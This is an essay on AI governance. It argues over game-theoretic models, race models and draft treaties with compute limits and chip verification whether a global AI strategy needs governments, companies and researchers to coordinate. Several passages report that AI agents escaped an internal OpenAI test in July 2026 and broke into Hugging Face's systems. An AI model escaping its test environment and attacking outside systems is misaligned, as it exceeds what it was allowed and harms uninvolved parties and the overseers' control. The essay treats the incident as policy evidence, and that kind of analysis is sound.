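# Coordination among governments, companies and researchers as a condition for a global AI strategy

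## Who would have to follow a global AI strategy

A global AI strategy is a common rule on what artificial intelligence (AI) people may build or use, when, and under what safeguards. It is global only if everyone able to break the rule follows it. As of December 2026, no such rule exists. Several governments have laws for their own territory, the large AI companies have published promises about their own conduct, and many of their employees have signed statements asking for more. None of these covers every organisation that could build the most capable systems.

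People are interested in a rule of this scope because they fear that AI systems will outgrow their makers' ability to understand or control them, and that one careless project could harm people in every country. Not everyone shares this fear. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology quoted in Scientific American, regards the big companies' talk of self-improving AI as hype.

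Some people think that even a good treaty between states could not establish a global AI rule by itself. Competing companies would also have to be able to follow the rule without losing their market to a rival that did not, and researchers would have to hold one another to it. On this view, a global strategy would need coordination among governments, companies and researchers, meaning that they choose compatible actions because each expects the others to do so. Laws, contracts, financial incentives and shared professional habits can all bring this about.

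### What each kind of actor controls

Governments make the laws, which gives them control over much of what an AI project needs. A government can forbid a company on its territory to train or sell a model. It can stop the export of the specialised chips that, housed in data centres, supply most of the compute (computing power) developers use to train and run their models. It can also open or close the border to engineers. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues from a 2018 strategy meeting, describes immigration control as a tool that governments use to speed up their own technical progress. China was then trying out ten-year visas for skilled foreigners. But no government can readily give orders to a laboratory in another country.

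Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that train AI models that are among the most capable yet built. They hold the money, the models and the data centres. The American company Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). There are few frontier developers. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote of the four biggest laboratories, meaning Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI.

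A 2017 survey by Seth Baum, summarised by Duettmann and colleagues, found 45 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. That figure isn't directly comparable with Berkowitz's, which is based on size. Berkowitz's shorter list is more useful for a rule about the most capable models, but its lack of any Chinese company is a large gap. Duettmann and colleagues were already naming Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in 2018.

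The number of people who would have to follow the strategy also grows whenever a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers set by training) are public. Anyone with enough hardware can run or alter such a model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A rule on release therefore has to bind the developer before publication, because afterwards it would have to bind everyone with suitable hardware.

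Researchers control their skills, their knowledge, and whether they agree to do the work. Duettmann and colleagues thought that respected researchers could send a strong signal to the rest of the field by declining to join a company with a bad reputation, though they were unsure whether such protest would be possible or effective outside the West. Researchers also depend on companies. According to the white paper's survey of the field, university students had far less compute than the top industrial laboratories, so a person who wants to work on the largest models mostly has to join a company.

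These groups overlap, since a state project is both a government and a frontier developer. Duettmann and colleagues observed that the state appears to have more influence over what organisations do in China than in the United States, although outsiders often see a single plan where there is a complicated mix of agencies and firms. Chinese companies may therefore need less separate persuasion to follow an agreement signed by their government than American companies would. The division into governments, companies and researchers fits the United States better than China.

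### The least such a strategy must contain

A global AI strategy needs at least a rule on what developers may train or release, and when. Suppose that nobody could train a model with more than a stated amount of compute until outside assessors had approved the safeguards on the developer's previous model. A government could break this rule by exempting a military project or by failing to enforce it against a local company. A company could break it by moving the work to a country that had not agreed to the rule. Researchers who disliked the rule could take their knowledge to whoever was ignoring it. A real rule would need far more detail, but governments, companies and researchers could get around almost any limit on training in these ways.

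A list of principles is not enough for a global AI strategy. In June 2018 the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, committed to a "Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence", and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an industry body, promised open dialogue about the technology's effects on society. A developer could subscribe to both and still not know whether it was allowed to start its next training run. Negotiators may also disagree about what the principles mean. Duettmann and colleagues give the example of "good" AI, which a Western negotiator might define as AI that respects human rights and a Chinese negotiator probably would not. A limit on training or release requires less agreement about values but much more compliance.

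One country's policy is not a global strategy either, even if the policy is strict and the country has most of the leading companies. By 2018 Canada, China, France, India, Japan and several others had national AI strategies, and at least fifteen more countries were exploring some policy or initiative. Duettmann and colleagues note that many of these plans gave priority to national leadership in some part of the field. Governments that each plan to lead are following separate strategies and may end up in a race.

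Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a slowdown in the United States alone would have to end before the safety work was done. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, agrees, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead. How far this counts against a national policy depends on how long one expects the safety work to take. Someone who expected to solve the main safety problems in six months could accept a national rule for that period.

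### The claim in its three parts

A global AI strategy requires states to agree on the rule and apply it to everyone under their law, which is the part that an intergovernmental agreement would cover. It also requires economic coordination, meaning arrangements that change what safety costs each company relative to its rivals, so that a company that complies does not lose its customers and investors to a careless one. Finally, it requires reputational coordination, in which researchers hold one another to the standard through esteem, hiring, publication and refusal to work, without legal force.

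Calling each of these a prerequisite means that the strategy cannot succeed without it. Even with all the required coordination in place, the strategy could still fail because the rule set its limit at the wrong point or because the safeguards it demanded did not work. The writer of one comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, thinks that slowing AI development works only as an international effort, but adds that a bad implementation could make matters worse.

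The claim that a global AI strategy requires coordination among governments, companies and researchers is a strong one. If each is necessary, a treaty with full economic backing would still fail without researchers' support, and a united research profession would fail without the treaty. One convincing example of a worldwide rule that held without one of the three would cast doubt on the claim. Many people who write about AI policy seem to need only the weaker claim that each kind of coordination makes the others easier. Evidence for the weaker claim is much easier to find, but it doesn't show that all three kinds are necessary.

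### An early version, from 2018

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with technologies it considers fundamental to the future of life, focused its 2018 strategy meeting on AGI and the great powers, after 72 per cent of respondents to its workshop survey voted for coordination as the theme. People from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain took part alongside academics and staff of safety organisations. In the resulting white paper, Duettmann and colleagues covered governments and major private actors in separate chapters and wrote of coordination on "international, national, and individual levels". They also acknowledged that their generally Western backgrounds would influence the result.

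They did not leave the matter to diplomats because they thought AGI differed from the earlier nuclear and space races. Nuclear weapons cost so much that only national governments could realistically build them, and private companies were not plausible players in the early space race either. Satellites could observe the sites in both cases. With AGI, they expected private companies to have a strong profit motive to go ahead, costs to fall, and observers to have trouble telling a dangerous project from a useful one. They thought hardware was fairly easy to monitor but software was hard. They were plainly right about the importance of private companies, but their prediction about costs has held up poorly at the frontier, where one company can now raise more than $80 billion in a share sale.

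The white paper expressed doubts about every level. It described governments as slow and committees as having a poor record with long plans, and it predicted that Congress, the White House and the courts would largely ignore the issue in the near future. A global council on AI safety, which others had proposed, might, like the United Nations, pass resolutions that nobody had sufficient reason to obey. For companies, the usual economic incentives might be weak compared with the advantages of getting to AGI first. The paper cited OpenAI's 2018 charter as somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI promised in it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did.

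The paper's most hopeful discussion concerned individuals. Research scientists and companies could set informal safety norms and shun those who ignored them, and governments could later turn the norms into enforceable rules. But according to the paper, people follow social norms well enough when little is at stake, and nobody knows how well such norms work when the stakes are very high and a first mistake leaves no chance to learn from it.

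Duettmann and colleagues remarked that perfect coordination among individuals, corporations and nation states seems unlikely without a robust set of incentives to cooperate. This is the closest they came to arguing that all the levels were necessary, but they never made that argument. Their doubts give a reason to look for help at one level when another falls short. That is compatible with the claim that governments, companies and researchers must all coordinate, but also with the view that a strong enough law would make the rest unnecessary.

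### Why the question became practical in 2026

*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from an internal OpenAI test and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had done it.

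An OpenAI spokesperson called the incident unprecedented in a statement included in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Who was harmed matters as much as the novelty when deciding who has to follow a rule. Hugging Face, the victim, had no part in the test, and no amount of caution in its own research would have made OpenAI's test safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) resisted treating the incident as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

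His other reason for alarm was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with ever less human work. People use the term for different stages of this process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and states that this has not happened. Amodei, writing in September, applied it to a process that he thought was already starting across the industry. The disagreement is mostly about the word, but a rule limiting "recursive self-improvement" would have to define it.

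Amodei published his call for a slower pace on the morning of 12 September. Within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed it in some form. (Amodei followed it on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on legislation, and OpenAI's leaders responded with their own proposal the same day.) In July, the employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* had already asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, arguing that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Scientific American reported that Anthropic intended to bring governments, researchers and rival companies together to work out whether a coordinated slowdown could function. These are nearly the same groups that the three-part claim names.

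The four companies' endorsement was not yet a rule, and Berkowitz pointed out that they had still to show they agreed on what "slow" meant or what the outside oversight would consist of. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, people would know the whole thing was a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season stunt. In theory the companies could have started that weekend, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists several obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the profits at stake, and President Trump's opposition.

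## What kind of problem coordination has to solve

A company that slows down for safety bears most of the losses itself, while everyone shares the benefit. This is the usual explanation for why companies that favour a slower pace do not adopt one. But it covers several situations, and a remedy that works in one can be useless in another.

A collective action problem arises when each actor's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. *Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) defines collective action more broadly, as the actions of two or more agents that in some way combine to achieve a result. Much collective action poses no such problem, because people who want the same thing can often get it by pursuing their own interests.

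Whether AI companies have such a problem depends on what they want. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists market incentives, liability laws and regulation as reasons for a company to develop its products responsibly, and finds that these appear weaker for AI companies than in other industries. Competition could weaken them further by rewarding speed. If the companies would still prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, as the paper suggests many would, each is going faster than it would like because of the others. But a company content with the higher risk would gain nothing it wanted from an agreement with the others, so only outside pressure could change its conduct.

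### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for each of the main situations.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players can each cooperate or defect. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, yet both would do better if both cooperated. Promises don't help much, because each player has a reason to break the promise even when sure that the other will keep it. The players need enforcement, meaning something that makes defection cost more than it gains. (This applies to players who meet once. Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes enforce cooperation themselves, by punishing a defection in the next round.)

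In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other does, but a hunter who tries it alone catches nothing. Hunting the stag together and each hunting rabbits are therefore both Nash equilibria, combinations of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. To hunt the stag, the hunters need trust, meaning good grounds for expecting the other to turn up. They don't need a penalty for desertion, because a hunter who is sure of the other doesn't want to desert.

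In pure coordination, the players only want their choices to match. Two laboratories that want to exchange accident reports need the same format, and either of two good formats will do. A signal, such as an announcement by a standards body, is enough for them to settle on one. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of de Neufville and Baum's review, gives common platforms for AI as another example.

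### A worked example

Two developers, A and B, can each be careful or fast. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both are fast, each gets 2. If only one is fast, it takes customers from the other and gets 4, while the other gets 1. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by being fast, since it gets 4 instead of 3 or 2 instead of 1, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both go fast and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

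Suppose that going fast also endangers both developers, perhaps by causing an accident that leads to a public backlash against the whole industry. Each developer's payoff then falls by the expected loss, *d*, whenever either or both go fast. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| Choices | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| A fast, B careful | 4 / 1 | 3.5 / 0.5 | 2.5 / −0.5 |
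| Both fast | 2 / 2 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

As long as *d* is below 1, a lone fast developer still gets more than 3, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. When *d* is above 1, a developer that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too, and the game becomes an assurance game. But a developer that expects its rival to be fast does better by going fast, however large *d* is. The rival creates the danger anyway, so a careful developer would lose its customers without preventing anything.

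The example also shows how much trust the developers need. A should be careful only if it thinks the probability that B will be careful is above 1/*d*. That threshold is two-thirds at *d* = 1.5 and a quarter at *d* = 4. As the shared danger grows, an agreement first becomes possible and then needs less trust to hold.

Enforcement and fear of the danger can partly replace each other. With no shared danger, a fine on fast developers has to exceed 1 to stop them. At *d* = 0.5, a fine of 0.6 is enough to turn the dilemma into an assurance game, because a lone fast developer then gets 2.9, less than 3. A fairly weak law could therefore be useful among developers who already worry about the danger, as long as they also have reason to trust one another.

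Developers act on the loss they expect, which may differ from the true one. If A puts *d* at 1.5 and B puts it at 0.5, B will go fast whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will go fast too despite its fears. Which remedy works therefore depends on whether the developers share a belief about the risk. If they agree that the danger is large, the most useful remedy is a way for each to check on the other. But checking on a developer that thinks the danger is small will only confirm that it is going fast, so someone has to change that developer's mind or penalise it.

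### Which game the AI race resembles

Many writers treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, uses the term for states that hesitate to invest in safety because a rival might put its own resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. The term also appears in the title of a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

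*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the goal is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Let *W* be the value of winning the race with a system that stays under control, *D* the loss if the winner loses control of it, and *q* the probability of losing control. If neither side builds the system, both get zero. A side that builds it while its rival holds back can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is below zero when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that threshold, each side does better to hold back if the other does, and the game is an assurance game. The threshold is 50 per cent if *D* equals *W*, and 10 per cent if *D* is nine times *W*. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more.

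The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. The essay uses this point against Hunter Ash, who had argued that a country should not stop unless it put the chance of doom well above 50 per cent, because a rival that secretly built a controllable system would have won for good. The reply is correct about the type of game, but Ash's worry still matters for how much trust the players need. The worse it is to be left behind by a cheat, the surer each side has to be that the other has stopped. The essay concludes that verification and assurance are the hard part.

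One commenter objected that leaders may value winning much more than the essay assumes, because superintelligence could let them personally live more or less forever rather than die of old age. That would raise the threshold. The author replied that government decision-makers, at least, mostly don't consider life extension.

Others have reached similar conclusions about states. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race, such as that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing is extremely dangerous, because it raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel et al., 2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest under certain conditions. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter account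 of the same work, leaves open whether those conditions hold today.

Much of the dispute over which game this is is about how large the danger is and who believes in it. Someone who regards talk of self-improving AI as hype, as Mark Riedl does, will estimate a low expected loss. An official or company head with that view would face a prisoner's dilemma even if everyone else faced an assurance game, and a global strategy has to account for both kinds of people.

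### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

With more than two developers, it also matters how their efforts combine. Economists call something a public good, such as a stable climate, if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. Blomquist and colleagues think that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company pays for its own safety measures but cannot collect payment from everyone they protect. A company may also free-ride, enjoying the benefits of others' safety work without paying for any. Tim Juvshik of Clemson University compares AI companies with subway passengers tempted to skip the fare. He concludes that regulation is often the only alternative where trust and goodwill cannot stop free riders.

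The economist Mancur Olson pointed out an exception, the "privileged group", in which at least one actor gains so much from a public good that it will provide the good whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might do this by enforcing safety standards that mainly serve their own interests, but add that uncoordinated decisions by individual powers could also make the race worse.

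Three developers might put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into safety. If safety depends on total effort, the world gets 16 units, and one more unit from any of them is equally useful. If it depends on the best effort, the world gets 9, and extra work helps only if it comes from the leader or overtakes the leader. If it depends on the weakest link, the world gets 2, and extra work by the other two developers doesn't help.

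Blomquist and colleagues find all of these in AI safety. They treat shared standards for safety assessment as a matter of total effort, like the rules on chlorofluorocarbons, which needed both producing and consuming countries. A breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) would be a best effort that everyone could then use. Basic safeguards and monitoring are a weakest-link problem, like disease surveillance, because an outbreak in one country can spread to all the others.

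For a global strategy, the least careful project seems to matter most, because it can harm outsiders on its own, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. This makes it harder to rely on a few conscientious companies. The strategy therefore needs a minimum standard that applies to everyone, and probably help for those who cannot afford to meet it. A strict rule that covers only some countries may move the work to the others, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight".

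A research breakthrough could ease the problem if it made safety take so little money and effort that even careless developers adopted it. But safety and capability research overlap. Better interpretability, the ability to see how a model arrives at its outputs, may help developers both supervise a system and build a more powerful one. The developer or country with the best safety methods may therefore want to keep them secret.

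### When well-meaning actors go ahead alone

A developer with good intentions can also go against the group. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider situations in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate the value of the step, and some overestimate it. If each acts on its own estimate, the group will take harmful steps too often, because it takes a step whenever the most optimistic member favors it.

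Their clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits before him but hadn't. Austin thought a few could do little harm, but the rabbits became Australia's most reviled pest. Releasing an open-weight model has the same structure, because a single developer can make an irreversible decision.

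If each of *n* actors independently misjudges a harmful step with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 5 per cent chance of error, this is 23 per cent for 5 actors and 92 per cent for 50. An error rate that looks acceptable for a single developer is therefore dangerous when there are many developers.

The formula assumes that the actors err independently, which is doubtful for AI developers because they read much of the same research and hire from one another. If they all made exactly the same errors, the chance that anyone would take the harmful step would be 5 per cent for any number of developers, but whenever one misjudged it, all of them would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a newer way in which errors could become linked. If many decision-makers consult the same few AI models before forming a judgement, the number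 of independent judgements could shrink towards the number of models, which the paper puts at three to five in practice. If fifty developers deferred completely to five independent models, the chance that anyone would take the harmful step would be 23 per cent instead of 92 per cent.

Correlated errors among AI advisers make lone mistakes rarer but shared mistakes much more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. When they err independently, all 14 are wrong together about once in twenty million questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, this happens about once in 66 questions, and no adviser dissents to signal the mistake. The data are synthetic, so the figures illustrate the effect but don't measure it in real panels.

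Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who judge a project harmful may never acquire the means to carry it out. If so, those able to build frontier AI are more optimistic about it than informed people in general, and they are more likely to misjudge a harmful step than one would guess from a survey of experts.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the members of such a group share their reasoning, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or leave the decision to a vote or an existing institution. Deferring to national law does not solve the problem for a technology with worldwide effects, because the country that views the step most favourably will probably be the one to allow it. This is one of the better arguments for a global rule, and it doesn't depend on anybody being greedy or hostile.

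The same arithmetic applies when any one party can block a good step. If 20 states must all ratify a treaty, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one rejects it is 64 per cent. Requiring everyone's consent therefore makes a good treaty easy to block by mistake.

There is also a case for acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm over history. They think that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, and that modern science, which rewards originality, is less deferential.

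### More teams and more information in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of rivalry and risk, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

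A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, not even its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but would win with a more dangerous system. With *n* teams, these effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity increase the danger. A higher *µ* reduces it, because skill then matters more to winning and cutting safety matters less. With five teams, *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the probability is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity reduces it to 20 per cent.

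Armstrong and colleagues derive separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely throughout this table. But when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

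Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind will cut its safety to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, *e*, up to complete safety, so a narrow lead means few precautions. But when enmity and *µ* are both low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

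This is compatible with the assurance game, in which the players need to know more about each other, because the information differs. In the race model it concerns capability, while players in an assurance game need to know whether the other side is being careful. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a developer's safeguards are in place without telling its rivals how close it is to a breakthrough. That may be difficult in practice, since access to a system's safeguards often reveals what the system can do.

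Rivals can also share knowledge as part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, whether it can prevent a race depends on how far apart the rivals are.

The race model is deliberately simple, with a single winner, who alone can cause a disaster, and teams that choose their safety level once, with no government to punish them. The Hugging Face incident fits the model badly because it did harm before anyone had won. The model is more useful for showing which changes might help than for estimating probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, agreeing on common aims and encouraging teams to merge. OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a safety-conscious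 rival that was close to success would have the effect of a merger if the company kept it.

### Regulation, markets and self-organisation

De Neufville and Baum's review covers government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation as the main kinds of solution to collective action problems. These correspond only roughly to the coordination of governments, companies and researchers.

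Regulation suits a prisoner's dilemma, because a government can punish a company that defects. States have no higher authority that can fine them all, so a treaty is in that respect closer to self-organisation by a small community of governments.

Markets work best when those who pay for a benefit can keep it from those who don't. De Neufville (2021), in his own summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that this makes it easier to align individual interests with those of the group, especially if the supply does not run out. Customers will pay for an AI system that makes fewer mistakes, but no company can charge everyone who benefits when a global catastrophe is avoided. Governments would have to change companies' costs, for example through liability law, to make them take that benefit into account. Economic coordination therefore depends partly on governments, even though it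 works through companies' own interests.

Self-organisation includes the standards researchers set for one another and the promises companies make without being legally required to. It should do well in pure coordination, and in assurance games where members can observe each other. It has the most trouble in a prisoner's dilemma with a large reward for defecting, unless the community can impose an equally large loss of esteem or access on defectors.

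According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, each kind of solution can help, but no single kind is likely to deal with every AI problem, and a mixture may work better. This is weaker than the claim that a global strategy needs governments, companies and researchers together. A mixture could be useful only because different problems have different remedies. For example, researchers could agree on a format for accident reports without a treaty, but a limit on training would still have to bind developers who think the danger is small.

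## What an agreement among governments would have to contain

An intergovernmental agreement on AI would have to settle what developers may not do, which states sign, how they detect a breach, what happens to a state that cheats, and how the limits change as the technology does. Governments have not negotiated anything this complete, but researchers have written several proposals.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a short, early draft of a treaty that would ban any model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a "conditional" treaty, which would let developers exceed a threshold as long as auditors found the risk acceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*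 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much fuller draft by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its fifteen articles would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

All of these measure training compute in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. In a limit of 10^24 operations, the number is a one followed by 24 zeros.

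| | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Ban above 10^24 operations, regulation above 10^21 | Audits above a threshold that government safety institutes would set | Ban above 10^24, prior approval above 10^22, limits on research |
| Signatories | Any state | Must include the United States and China | The United States and China first, then as many others as possible |
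| Detection | States report their own hardware; inspection rules left to later talks | Model audits, checks on cloud customers, chip tracking, inspections | Chip register, monitored data centres, inspectors at training runs, whistleblowers |
| Breach | Report to the UN Security Council | Each state must pause a risky model; no penalty for a state that refuses | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
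| Revision | Conference at least once a year | Safety institutes revise the threshold | Technical body can act for 30 days; the two leading states must then agree |

The 2025 proposals cover detection far more fully than the 2023 draft, in which states promised only to negotiate an inspection protocol in good faith.

### Compute, capability or use

Compute is convenient to limit because officials can count chips and estimate how much computation the chips will perform before anyone knows how capable the model will be. More training compute also tends to produce a more capable model. But this observed pattern has exceptions, so a compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

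Treaty drafts generally set lower thresholds than national laws. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models as a systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and an executive order by President Biden required developers to report models above 10^26. The treaty proposals they reviewed start between 10^21 and 10^25. A low limit leaves a margin for error but makes the agreement harder to accept. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that, by mid-2025, had already used more than the 10^24 operations their draft would allow.

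A limit on capability would address the danger more directly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the example of a rule against systems that can replicate themselves without human help. Scher and colleagues would also prefer a capability limit, but point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Tests on a finished model are also unreliable. Rewording a prompt can change the result considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for the conditional treaty than for an outright ban, because auditors would have to decide during training whether a developer could continue.

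Governments could instead limit particular uses, for example by requiring companies to test whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. That would leave research unrestricted, but a rule about release would not have covered OpenAI's internal test in July 2026, from which agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Checking that nobody is using an existing model for something dangerous is also much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one, because it requires monitoring what people ask the model to do.

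### Who would have to sign

Any such agreement has to include the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

The countries that make chips matter almost as much. Taiwan is the most awkward case, because it produces most of the world's AI chips but many states do not recognise it as a country. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a precedent. Taiwan does not count as a party to the treaty today, but it has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

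Other states would need a reason to join. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, requests by members to buy AI chips from one another would be approved by default, while requests from outsiders would be refused by default. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and a share in AI's benefits are the most promising incentives. A country with no prospect of building a frontier model might find joining a good bargain, since it would gain access to chips and give up very little.

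### How the parties would detect a breach

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that developers accurately described the computing they declared, and that there was no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, think six largely independent methods could eventually provide this assurance. But they expect that states could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

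**Chip supply records** would show where new chips go. They would be easier to compile because very few companies are in a position to make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for them, and only ASML sells a lithography machine critical to making those processors. China is building its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last. Supply records cannot show what a chip is doing, and they miss chips bought before the records began or smuggled since.

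Companies already keep sales records and the United States controls exports of advanced chips, but an international register is still a proposal. Public knowledge is incomplete, though intelligence agencies probably know more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent of them.

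**Data-centre inspection** can confirm that the chips in the register are where their owner says they are. Finding undeclared sites is harder, although large data centres are difficult to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, their unit of measurement. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their draft would nevertheless require owners to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025), which they admit will be hard to enforce.

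*How to Catch a GPU* points out that if states could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden data centres only once, when the agreement began. States can already use satellite images and company documents for such a search, but they cannot yet inspect foreign data centres under a treaty.

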